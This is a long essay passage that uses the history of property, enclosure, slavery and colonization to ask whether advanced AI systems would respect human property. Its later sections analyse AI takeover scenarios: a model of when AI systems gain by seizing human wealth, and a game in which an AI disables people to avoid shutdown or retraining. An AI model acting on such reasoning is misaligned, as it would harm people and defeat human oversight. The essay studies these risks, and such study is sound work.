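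The economic historian Douglass North put more weight on rulers. A state strong enough to enforce property rights is also strong enough to take property, and a king who needs money for a war may do so even if it hurts the economy. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, note that medieval states mostly repaid their lenders because they wanted to borrow again, but this protection failed when a better source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late 13th century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich military order, in similar circumstances. Private property survived as an institution in both kingdoms despite these confiscations.

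Demsetz's theory is little help in predicting such losses. Demsetz argues that if people can trade rights at no cost, resources end up in much the same uses whoever owns them at the start, and only the distribution of wealth differs. A society then has good reason to keep property as an institution, but no particular reason to leave it with its present owners. The main exception is that seizing some people's property frightens everyone else, which is why Assadi expects AI systems to respect human property.

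### How foragers became owners

For most of human history people lived by hunting and gathering, and many of their societies enforced sharing. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who called this "socially enforced altruism". A hunter who killed a large animal had to hand it over to the group. Groups ridiculed and shunned skilled hunters who refused to share, and sometimes killed them.

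Sharing made sense because hunting success is unpredictable and meat spoils. If each of ten hunters independently succeeds one day in five, a hunter who eats alone has fresh meat on 20 percent of days, while a group that shares has some on 89 percent. *The economics of early inequality* adds that weapons were widely available, so nobody could easily hoard by force. However, the evidence comes largely from recent foragers. Thomson et al. relay a warning that these groups may be poor models for the distant past because they often live on marginal land and deal with farming neighbors.

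Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that sharing norms held farming back. Someone who plants barley has to wait months for a harvest that relatives may then claim, as happened to would-be farmers among the !Kung of Botswana in the 20th century. A family benefits from respecting other people's fields only if most of its neighbors do the same, so one family could not change the custom alone. That would explain why people took up farming independently in at most about a dozen places, although foragers knew how plants grow.

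On this account, property came before farming in a few unusual groups of foragers, who had settled at rich sites and owned houses and food stores. When the climate became warmer and steadier, from about 11,500 years ago, they could extend ownership to crops and livestock, which are easier to mark and defend than wild game. Property made farming worthwhile and became more valuable once people farmed.

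This order of events challenges both Demsetz and Boserup. Population in the Levant had been flat or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there, and Bowles and Choi find no good evidence that the first farmers got more food per hour of work than foragers. They rely on the ages of skeletons, traces of storerooms and a mathematical model, so their account is plausible but far from proven. Boserup could still be right about later farmers, who did face growing populations.

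*The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) finds that in Europe and the Near East, large differences in wealth were rare and short-lived for at least four thousand years after farming began. It suggests that the ox-drawn plow changed this by making land and draft animals scarce relative to labor, which raised the value of owning them. Early states and slavery later helped make inequality permanent. The plow is perhaps the closest ancient parallel to automation, since it also shifted value from work to material wealth.

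Even then, the rich families kept changing, because a society can stay unequal for thousands of years while hardly any family stays rich. Bowles and Fochesato measure how strongly wealth passes from parents to children with an estimate of 0.476, taken from more recent small farming societies. At that rate, a family with ten times the typical wealth has children with about three times the typical wealth on average (10^0.476), and grandchildren with about 1.7 times.

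### One plague, two results

The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, made labor scarce but left the land and buildings intact. Parliament's Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level, but landowners competed for workers, and real wages roughly doubled over the next century. Before the plague, most English peasants were serfs or close to it, owing their lord labor and needing permission to leave. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared.

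In eastern Europe, lords eventually responded to scarce labor by restricting peasants' freedom to move instead. A Polish law of 1496 limited peasants' right to leave their villages, and Russia's law code of 1649 tied them to the land permanently.

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar explained why scarce labor can lead to serfdom. Free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work cannot all exist together. Suppose a peasant can grow ten sacks of grain, whether on empty land or on an estate. No landowner can hire that peasant for less than ten sacks, which leaves the landowner nothing. If the law ties the peasant to the estate, the landowner can hand over six sacks and keep four. The theory fits Russia, which was acquiring huge areas of thinly settled land. As Domar recognized, it does not fit England after the plague, where landowners had the same motive but failed to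 tie peasants to their estates.

The historian Robert Brenner concluded in 1976 that population could not be the deciding factor, since similar losses of people had opposite results. He stressed the balance of power between lords and peasants. Many western villages had long managed their own fields and resisted their lords together, while villages in the east were newer and weaker. The comparison shows that politics can determine the result of a shock to the value of labor. It doesn't prove that village organization was decisive, because towns and the grain trade also differed between the regions.

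Private landholding survived in both England and eastern Europe, but the ownership of labor changed. English lords gradually lost their claims on peasants' work, while eastern peasants lost the right to sell their work to the highest bidder. Domar's argument starts from scarce labor, whereas advanced AI would make labor plentiful. Landowners would then have no reason to force people to work, but they would also have no reason to compete for workers and bid up wages, as English landowners had done.

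### Did England grow because property was secure?

In 1688 the Dutch ruler William of Orange invaded England, King James II fled, and Parliament gained lasting control over taxes and royal borrowing. North and Weingast treat this as when English property became safe. Earlier kings had raised money through forced loans. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After 1688 the Crown could not change the terms of its debts without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, and North and Weingast take this as a sign that lenders now trusted the state.

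Critics doubt that much changed after 1688. *1688 and All That* argues that English property had been relatively secure since the 13th century. According to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, Gregory Clark found no break in interest rates after 1688. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply to North and Weingast's paper of the same title, Sussman and Yafeh found that the extra interest lenders charged for the risk of British debt stayed high for decades and even rose.

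Government borrowing can rise because lenders are more willing or because the government needs more money. England was at war with France for almost all of those nine years, so the tenfold increase is by itself weak evidence that lenders trusted the government more. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still defends 1688 as a turning point, but credits different reforms than North and Weingast did.

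In contrast, Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood argue in Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (2026) that property rights held Europe back because they were too strong and rigid. Great families used legal settlements to stop heirs from selling, mortgaging or dividing their estates. In 1697 Zenobia Hough had a buyer for her houses, fields and water mill near Manchester but could not sell, because a settlement put her husband in charge and he had been missing for 14 years. On another estate, the settlement did not include the right to cut timber, so nobody cut any for 67 years and the old trees rotted.

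Parliament could release such property by passing an act for a single estate. Before 1688 kings often cut sessions short, and Parliament passed about 25 acts per session. Afterwards it met every year, and by the late 18th century it was passing as many as 200 a session. It passed 3,233 estate acts between 1689 and 1830. It also let local groups take over roads, charge tolls and buy land compulsorily. In *The Glorious Revolution and Access to Parliament*, Dimitruk (2023) found that the probability that a bill came from a gentry family rather than an aristocratic one rose by 14 to 27 percentage points after the Revolution, so Parliament also served landowners below the aristocracy.

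The two accounts are compatible if Parliament treated old and new claims differently. It overrode old property rights that blocked investment, usually with compensation, but Bogart (2007) notes that it rarely cancelled the rights it had given to people who improved roads and rivers. Those investors could therefore rely on their rights even while Parliament kept changing older ones.

If North and Weingast are right, a growing economy mainly needs a government that cannot seize property, and people worried about their property in an AI boom should want firm legal limits on the state. If Dimitruk and Southwood are right, rapid change requires someone with the power to rearrange old property rights, and owners benefit when they control that power. English landowners benefited because they sat in Parliament. Rulers elsewhere who tried reform without landowners' confidence mostly failed. Joseph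 II of Austria formally abolished serfdom in 1781, but the Crown kept enforcing landlords' privileges, and former serfs stayed tied to their landlords until 1848.

Dimitruk and Southwood have the better description of what Parliament did, since the thousands of acts can be counted. Their claim that these acts made the Industrial Revolution possible is harder to establish. Estate acts clustered around London and the industrializing North West, where changing the use of land was most profitable, so economic growth was also creating demand for acts. Bogart and Richardson likewise found that Parliament responded to public demand for reorganizing property. Whether the acts drove growth or responded to it, England's record is poor evidence that existing claims survive a period of growth unchanged.

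### Who gained from enclosure?

Enclosure was the largest of these rearrangements. In many English villages, a farmer owned narrow strips scattered across several big fields, and villagers grazed animals on common land. Enclosure replaced these with separate, compact farms. At first, every landowner in the village had to agree. By the 1740s Parliament was passing enclosures with 90 percent support from landowners, in the 1750s with 80 percent, and later with 75 percent. Parliament passed 3,682 enclosure acts between 1600 and 1815, nearly all of them after 1688.

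Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) estimated the effects of enclosure in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*. Villages that chose to enclose may already have been different from those that didn't, so a simple comparison could mislead. Heldring and colleagues therefore used the element of chance in whether a petition passed. Committees of local members of Parliament checked each petition against a long list of legal requirements, and some committees were stricter than others. A village whose neighbors' petitions tended to pass was more likely to get its own through, whatever the quality of its fields.

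Using this method, Heldring and colleagues estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. That figure applies to villages whose enclosure depended on luck in Parliament, and these had a lot to gain. For the average village, they put the effect 75 to 78 percent lower, or about 10 to 11 percent. Separate data on individual plots show rents rising by about a quarter. Farmers in enclosed villages grew more turnips and rotated their crops, which had been hard to organize when neighbors' animals wandered across everyone's strips.

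The gains were unequal. Enclosure raised the Gini coefficient for landholding in a village by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. Consent depended on the value of land rather than the number of owners, so three people with 76 percent of the value could overrule a hundred smallholders. Some customary rights to common land were hard to prove, and people who had depended on them could end up with nothing. Enclosure was also expensive, so a smallholder might receive a more valuable plot but have to sell it to cover the costs.

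Dimitruk and Southwood think nearly everyone ended up with more valuable holdings. That may be true of people with a recognized title, but Heldring and colleagues' figures on inequality, and the larger number of people who left enclosed villages, suggest that many others lost out. Private property became stronger and large owners did well, but many of the poorest people lost what little they had.

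### When people were the property

New technology can also strengthen slavery, a brutal form of property. Separating the fiber of American cotton from its seeds by hand took so long that the crop was barely worth growing inland, until Eli Whitney's cotton gin mechanized the work in 1793. American output rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to roughly 4 million in 1860, while the number of enslaved people rose from 700,000 to almost 4 million.

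Prices are better evidence of the cotton gin's effect on slavery than the growth of the enslaved population, since the free population grew even faster. A young man sold as a field hand in New Orleans cost roughly three times as much in 1860 as in 1800, even though there were far more enslaved people by then, so planters' demand must have grown even faster than the enslaved population. Slaveholders moved or sold about a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands. The United States had courts, markets and elections throughout, and its property law helped to enforce slavery and these sales and forced moves.

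Slavery and serfdom ended mainly because governments abolished them, on terms that varied widely. Demsetz suggests that slavery could end through trade, because enslaved people could pay for their freedom out of what they would earn as free workers. Some did, but most owned nothing, could not borrow against future wages, and lived under laws that made it hard for owners to free them.

| Place and date | People freed | Who paid the owners |
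|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1833 | About 800,000 | British taxpayers, £20 million |
| Russia, 1861 | More than 20 million serfs | Former serfs, through decades of payments for land |
| Washington, D.C., 1862 | About 3,000 | Federal government, up to $300 per person |
| Rest of the United States, by 1865 | About 4 million | Nobody |

Britain's payment to slaveholders equaled about 40 percent of a year's government spending, but less than half of the assessed price of the people freed. Because they were not paid in full, even British slaveholders suffered expropriation as it is usually defined. The people they had enslaved received no money, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay for much of the week until 1838.

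When slavery was abolished, American slaveholders lost claims worth about $3 billion, well over half of a year's national income. The South stayed poor for decades, partly because of the war, but property rights in land, buildings and shares survived and the American economy kept growing. A government can evidently abolish one very large class of property without destroying confidence in the rest. Abolition was good for the people it freed, but it gives other owners less reason to think they are safe because a large seizure would wreck the whole system.

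### What did abolishing property cost Russia?

Between 1918 and 1921, under the policy later known as War Communism, Russia's new Bolshevik government nationalized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants, banned private trade and planned to abolish money. In AXRP, Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. In 1921 Lenin gave up requisitioning and allowed private trade again.

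War Communism did not cause all of this. Such figures usually start from 1913, so they include the years of the First World War. In 2011, the economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found that Russia's economy had held up better during the world war than scholars had thought, and had done correspondingly worse in the civil war that followed. Most of the collapse therefore came in the years of War Communism. But in those years armies also fought over the main grain and coal regions, foreign powers blockaded the ports, and the railways broke down. The recovery after 1921 does not help separate these causes, because peace and private trade returned at nearly the same time.

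Other evidence does suggest that the policy contributed to the collapse. Peasants sowed less land when they expected officials to take the surplus, and city workers left for the countryside to find food. Illegal traders supplied much of what the cities ate, so the government never fully abolished markets, and this trade probably prevented something worse. At most, the figures support the claim that the policy made a wartime collapse considerably deeper, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the collapse it caused.

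North and South Korea had similar incomes in 1945, according to Johnson's *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity* (2025), and the same war later hit both. South Korea, where private property is secure, now produces about 45 times as much per person as in 1946, after growing roughly 5 percent a year. In the North, income has not risen for decades. The two countries also differ in trade, alliances and politics, so property rights can't explain the whole gap. South Korea has not always protected property, either. In the early 1950s, its government made landlords give up much of their land for payments that inflation soon made nearly worthless.

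The damage in Russia came largely because people stopped working, planting and investing. That mechanism would be weaker if machines did nearly all the work. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raises this objection to Assadi, arguing that property helps an economy by getting useful work out of its owners, and that people who do nothing useful have no work to withhold. People who build chip factories and power stations would still need to trust that nobody will seize what they build. But taking shares from people who only collect dividends might harm the economy much less than taking grain from peasants did, provided active investors believed they would not be next.

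### The owners who left no trace

Property looks more secure in the historical record than it was for individual owners. Suppose a family has a 20 percent chance in each generation of losing its land through war, debt or confiscation. After ten generations, only about 11 percent of the original families would still have their land (0.8^10). Yet the land would have an owner at every date, and the court records would show property rights working normally.

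The losers also left fewer records. A villager with a deed appears in the enclosure papers, but one who had simply always grazed a cow on the common may not. Foraging peoples kept no land registers. Patel's example of the American government also omits the losers, since the government that now has authority over Apple once enforced slavery and took Native land.

Every complex economy has had property, but this is partly a result of selection. Societies without secure property may have produced less, and stronger neighbors may have absorbed them. If so, the surviving examples show that property helps a society compete when output depends on motivating millions of people, but they are weaker evidence that it would help when output doesn't depend on that.

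Goldstein and Salib find it encouraging that markets erode old fortunes. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and Andrew Carnegie's steel business once dominated their industries, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. This is reassuring to people who have little property and can earn a living by working, but it would worry people who could live only on what they already own. Spreading savings across the whole stock market would protect them from the decline of any one company, but not from a change in the law or from new owners taking a growing share of all wealth.

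### New things to fight over

AI is already making things valuable before the law has settled who owns them, much as the fur trade did with hunting land around Quebec. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, call these contestable inputs. Online text and images are the best-known case. They were free to view, and few people thought about who could train a machine on them until AI companies started doing it. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of the newspaper's articles, and the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of the agency's pictures. OpenAI claims fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission.

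Beraja and Yuchtman expect similar disputes over many other inputs. Delivery drones need radio frequencies and low-altitude airspace above cities, and delivery robots compete with pedestrians for the sidewalk. Medical AI makes genetic data more valuable. The testing company 23andMe gave the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline access to its customers' data in 2018, and many customers of such companies may not realize that their data is being shared or sold. It is unclear who owns a compound that AI finds in an organism from an unclaimed part of the deep sea. Rights to an AI system's answers can now be disputed too, because a rival can use them to train its own system.

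None of these disputes threatens property as an institution. Courts and legislatures will probably define new rights once the stakes are high enough, as Demsetz would predict. It is much less certain who will hold those rights, and enclosure is a discouraging precedent for people with weak claims. A newspaper with lawyers and registered copyrights resembles the landowner with a deed, while the millions of people who wrote forum posts are closer to the villagers who grazed a cow on the common.

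The most valuable new property may be the AI systems themselves. Assadi proposes that advanced AI systems with lasting goals should earn wages and own property, and that nobody should own them. People could still own land, data centers and shares in AI companies. In AXRP, Assadi compares the change with the end of slavery, after which owners kept their other property but could no longer own people. If governments adopted this proposal, they would have to decide, as Parliament did in 1833, whether to compensate the owners and who should pay.

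## When have stronger groups taken everything from weaker ones?

Weaker societies have lost very different amounts when stronger ones took control of them. Some Indian royal families kept their palaces, land and incomes through nearly two centuries of British rule. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania lost their whole island in about thirty years. If AI systems came to hold most of the world's power, these two precedents would imply very different outcomes for humans.

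Assadi expects something closer to the Indian outcome, provided that AI systems own property themselves. If some of them took everything people owned, all other owners would fear being next. Those owners would invest and trade less, leaving the takers with less to buy. AI systems with savings would therefore leave human property alone, even if they felt no affection for people.

The main example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main deterrent is the damage that taking their property would do to everyone's trust in property. The gain would also be small, at about $3,000 for each of the some 340 million other Americans.

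Alaska's own history suggests that a seizure frightens other owners only if they think they are in the same position as the victims. In 1955, the Supreme Court ruled in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* that the government owed a Tlingit group no compensation for timber from land the group had long occupied, because the Constitution did not protect that kind of claim as property. The ruling gave Alaskans with ordinary deeds no reason to fear for their own property.

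### How much fear would be enough?

Suppose people hold a share h of all wealth and AI systems hold the rest, 1 − h. If the AI systems take the people's share, they own everything, but the precedent adds p to the chance that they will later lose it all. If they were otherwise perfectly safe, their expected shares would be

without taking: 1 − h

after taking: 1 − p

The AI systems gain by taking people's wealth whenever the added risk, p, is below people's share of total wealth, h. If people hold 1 percent, an added risk of just over 1 percent is enough to deter the AI systems. If people hold 50 percent, the added risk has to be above 50 percent, because taking it would double what the AI systems own.

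By this arithmetic, people are safer when they own a small share of total wealth. They would own a small share if, as Assadi expects, AI systems earn more than people and eventually control most property. A small share need not mean poverty. If total wealth grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything people own today.

The calculation treats all AI systems as one owner, though, while Assadi's argument depends on there being many. If a group with a share t takes everything people have, its wealth rises from t to t + h, and the added risk needed to deter it is

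p = h / (t + h)

| People's share of wealth | Takers own all the rest | Takers own 9% | Takers own 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 98% |

A group of AI systems with little property has much more to gain relative to what it owns, so a small fear would not stop it. Richer AI systems would have to stop it, and Assadi suggests that they might police one another for this reason.

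The algebra also leaves out the damage a fight would do. Assadi points out that weaker groups often do a lot of damage before they lose, as insurgencies show. If people could destroy 2 percent of all wealth while losing, seizing their 1 percent share would leave the takers worse off, even if nobody feared being next. But the takers could instead proceed gradually, through a series of small legal changes that might frighten nobody.

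The algebra's biggest gap is that it doesn't determine how large p would be. That depends on whether other owners would see the seizure as a threat to themselves and whether they could do anything about it.

### When would the fear disappear?

Assadi's first condition is that there are many AI systems. A single system that could run the whole economy would have no other owners to frighten. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly on existing chips, at only 5 to 10 percent, because such a system could not quickly get more chips and would have to generate its own data. This estimate dates from January 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding makes a slow arrival look less certain, although a doubling falls short of an explosion and computing power was also growing.

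The second condition is that AI arrives gradually. Assadi expects AI to surpass people at different tasks at different times, so AI systems would spend years working with people and using their banks, contracts and courts. By the time they no longer needed people, their wealth would depend on the same legal system. If a powerful society of AI systems instead encountered human society suddenly, its wealth would not depend on human laws.

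AI systems must also be imperfect at coordinating. If they could agree perfectly on how to divide everything, they would not need a general rule against taking. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would make them perfect coordinators, because even fully rational parties hide information from one another and cannot always bind their future selves. Even if they jointly built another AI to enforce an agreement, one party could hide a back door in it.

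A group that coordinates much better than others does not necessarily take their property. Amazon is far better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not seize the ice cream. The example would be more convincing if Amazon held back for fear that its own property would be taken next. The police, who are much stronger than Amazon, also protect the seller, and advanced AI systems might have no such power above them.

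Assadi is not certain that property rights for AI would work. On AXRP, Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Can owners who produce nothing be singled out?

Filan, AXRP's host, doubts that taking human property would frighten AI systems that still do useful work. Other Americans can easily imagine being in the place of Alaskans, who also work, but AI systems that ran the economy would be in a different position from people whose work had lost all value. If those systems took property only from owners who produced nothing, productive owners might reasonably conclude that they were safe.

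Assadi replies that today's productive AI systems will become obsolete too. An early model might work for years and save its wages, then find that newer models do everything better. It would then live off its property, like the people whose property it had helped take. A rule that the useless may lose everything is therefore dangerous for anyone who expects to outlive their usefulness, including these AI systems.

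This is a good answer if AI systems expect to become obsolete and still care about their property afterwards. Filan suggests that some might avoid obsolescence through repeated upgrades. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too, and Filan answers that engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be. Human pensioners are protected partly because workers expect to retire, but also because pensioners can vote and have children who love them. Human owners might have to rely on AI systems' fear of obsolescence without that additional protection.

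Even AI systems that never became obsolete might worry about a strike. Suppose the best systems do 60 percent of all work and weaker ones do the rest. If the best systems seized human property, the weaker ones might demand higher pay for the added risk or refuse to work. Filan objects that the best systems could also seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could threaten to wreck the hardware first. Whether that threat would work depends on how well the best systems could guard the computers, which neither Filan nor Assadi claims to know.

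Filan also worries about a chain reaction, in which one AI system seizing someone's property makes other seizures more likely. If each of 200 systems independently has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing property, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" and again hopes that the other systems would step in.

Japan cut off the samurai when it no longer needed them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions that their skill with swords lost its value once conscripted peasants had rifles and artillery. In 1876 the government replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds that paid too little interest for many families to live on. Some samurai revolted the next year and lost. Yet during the same decade the government made ordinary landowners more secure by giving farmers title deeds to their land. A stipend is closer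 to a pension than to land, but the episode fits Filan's objection better than Assadi's reply.

### British India

India is one of Assadi's main examples of conquerors who did not take everything. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, won control of Bengal in 1757 and the right to collect taxes there in 1765. To get that revenue, the Company needed Indian farmers to keep farming and Indian officials to keep the accounts.

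In 1793 the East India Company declared that the zamindars, who had collected land taxes for earlier rulers, owned their land as long as they paid a fixed tax on time. It auctioned the estates of those who fell behind. Between 1794 and 1807 it sold estates that accounted for about 41 percent of the land tax in Bengal and neighboring Bihar. Property rights in land became stronger there, but many of the existing owners lost their estates.

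The history of the Indian princes partly supports Assadi's argument about fear. From 1848 the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it took Awadh, a long-standing ally. The next year most of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and many dispossessed rulers and landlords joined the revolt. The annexations were only one of several causes, but in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and annexations largely stopped. More than 500 princely states, with about two fifths of India's territory, lasted until independence in 1947.

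The princes' fear mattered because Britain could not rule without Indians. Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by more than five to one in 1857, and Indians paid the taxes that funded both. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Independent India, which no longer needed the princes as allies, then took over Hyderabad by force, and in 1971 it abolished the pensions it had promised them.

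### The Cherokee Nation

By the late 1820s, the Cherokees of the American Southeast had done most of what American officials asked. Many farmed with plows. They had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and richer families held enslaved people, as their white neighbors did. Their treaties with the federal government recognized their land.

Georgia wanted that land anyway. The state extended its own laws over Cherokee territory, barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court, and gave their land to its citizens in a lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, but President Andrew Jackson's administration did not protect the Cherokees. In 1835 a small faction, acting without the Cherokee government's authority, signed away the whole eastern homeland for $5 million and land farther west. Soldiers forced out most of the remaining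 Cherokees in 1838. About 16,000 people had to leave, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

Assadi argues that the removal was irrational because other tribes learned from it not to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. He blames Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land, and contrasts the removal with Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan. Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and to hand over the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale".

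Assadi, who admits to not being an expert on this history, draws the contrast too sharply. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native land claims within the state. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then give up land to pay it off. Other tribes kept negotiating after the removal and made about fifty treaties with the United States between 1853 and 1856, though they may have signed because they had little choice.

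Assadi is probably right that the removals were costly. One war against Seminoles who refused to leave Florida cost the federal government more than $30 million. But federal taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden, while Georgians who won the land lottery got farms. A seizure can be bad for a society and still benefit the people who push for it. White Georgians also had little reason to fear being next, because the state had chosen its victims by race.

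A few hundred Cherokees in North Carolina managed to stay, partly because a white merchant, William Holland Thomas, bought land for them in his own name. This supports Assadi's view that having a place inside the stronger group's legal system is valuable. It also shows that adopting similar laws was not enough, because the deed had to name an owner whom the state would respect.

### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of conquerors who gained by taking everything. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. Their long isolation had left them with much simpler tools than the newcomers had. In the 1820s sheep farmers spread across their hunting grounds. The fighting that followed killed more than 200 colonists and probably 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. By 1835 officials had moved nearly all the survivors, about 200, to Flinders Island.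 Only 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847.

The Tasmanians were able to bargain with the colony, but they had no way to make it keep its promises. Although they were British subjects in name, the colony recognized none of their land claims and its courts would not accept their testimony. The colony's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the remaining groups to stop fighting, though Assadi says that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the groups left under a negotiated agreement. In 1846 Aboriginal people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had kept their side of it.

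Many Aboriginal people in Tasmania today trace their descent to women who lived with seal hunters on the nearby islands, so the common claim that the Tasmanians died out completely is false.

### What did the conquerors need?

| | British India | Cherokee Nation | Tasmania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared legal system | Partly, through courts, land titles and treaties | Partly, but Georgia shut Cherokees out of its courts | In name only |
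| Ability to bargain | Considerable | Some, with little power to enforce a deal | Little, with no power to enforce a deal |
| Gap | Moderate, and Indians were far more numerous | Small in farming and law, huge in numbers | Very large |
| What the conquerors wanted | Taxes from Indian work | Land for settlers | Land for sheep |
| What the weaker side lost | Independence, revenue and many estates | Nearly all of its homeland | The whole island |

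The losses line up better with what the conquerors wanted than with how large the gap in sophistication was. The British in India needed people to work and pay taxes, while the settlers in Georgia and Tasmania wanted the land without the people living on it. Assadi suggests that conquerors take more when the gap is larger, which fits Tasmania. But the Cherokees were much closer to the settlers around them in farming, law and literacy than the Tasmanians were to theirs, and they still lost nearly everything.

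In Assadi's other examples of restraint, the conquerors also spared people who were useful to them. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, but their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them that they would gain more by taxing its farmers. After Spain conquered Mexico, the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because, according to Assadi, this made the country easier to run.

Advanced AI would make human work much less useful, so in this respect people would be more like the Cherokees and Tasmanians than like Indian farmers. But they would start in a better position than any colonized people did, because AI systems would begin under human law and people would own nearly everything at first, including the courts and the computers. The three main cases are also too few to establish a general rule, and too closely related, since they all come from the British Empire or a country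 that grew out of it.

### Is colonization the closest precedent?

Carvalho considers the worst outcome of advanced AI unlikely but possible, and calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism its closest precedent. Unlike Assadi, he worries mainly that a small group of people who control AI could stop needing anyone else, and that the rest could lose their skills and social ties.

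Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families, and suppressed religious rituals, hunting and fishing. This left many communities without the role models and shared customs that had taught each generation how to live. Many members could neither keep up the old way of life nor succeed in the new economy. Carvalho thinks AI could cause a similar collapse of human abilities, which would make people easier to replace.

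One way this could happen is that AI discourages people from learning skills. Suppose AI improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 percent of them. Fewer students think learning to program is worthwhile, so the next group of programmers is weaker, and the same AI now beats 95 percent of them. Firms then use more AI, and even fewer students learn to program. People could also lose broader abilities if they stop practicing the simpler tasks that build them, and young people could lose role models when the adults around them have no work.

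The first part of this is plausible, since people consider their prospects when they choose careers. But students could switch to other skills as long as some still paid, and AI can also teach people. Carvalho offers the loop as a possibility and does not estimate how strong it would be.

The comparison with colonization is also limited because Indigenous societies suffered epidemics, wars and forced removals, and nobody can say how much of their loss came from discouragement alone. A country that lost its jobs to machines might keep its schools, families and government. Carvalho's precedent is most useful as a warning that people can lose more than property when an economy no longer has a place for them, and it is weaker evidence about what AI systems would do to human owners.

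### Would peace require useful human work?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a simple game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to show why people and AI systems might fight. Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can shut it down or retrain it whenever its goals conflict with the owner's. A capable AI with different goals would have a reason to disable people first, and people would have a reason to act before it did. The table shows each side's payoff for every combination of choices.

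| | The other side attacks | The other side does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Do not attack | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each in peace. The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. If both sides gained more from peace than from victory, the problem would be much easier.

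Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides can then gain from trade. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. War remains possible because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. The law can help by giving each side a reason to expect peace.

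The result depends on trade continuing for a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which counts future gains for less than present ones, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than an attack. In their model, an attacker also loses its earlier gains from trade. If attackers could keep those gains, an attack would become tempting once fewer than 1,667 trades remained.

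People would therefore need something to sell for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that it may be possible even if AI is better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would lose her $500 in legal fees, so she pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do them. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to do work that would otherwise need chips.

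This works only if people don't need much of whatever the AI is short of. People can live without chips, but they need energy and land. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself and keep the energy. Even when trade is possible, people's pay might not cover their cost of living, just as the work of England's horses stopped covering their upkeep.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people who had something to offer one another, so they help little in judging what happens when one side has nothing to offer.

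Assadi thinks AI systems would respect people's property in order to protect their own, even if human work were no longer useful and people lived entirely off that property. Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares a future with very capable robots to a country where one might retire. Retirees need to be safe from robbery and able to buy what they want with their savings, but they don't need the locals to value their skills. Hanson therefore cares less about what robots value than about whether they obey a law that also protects people.

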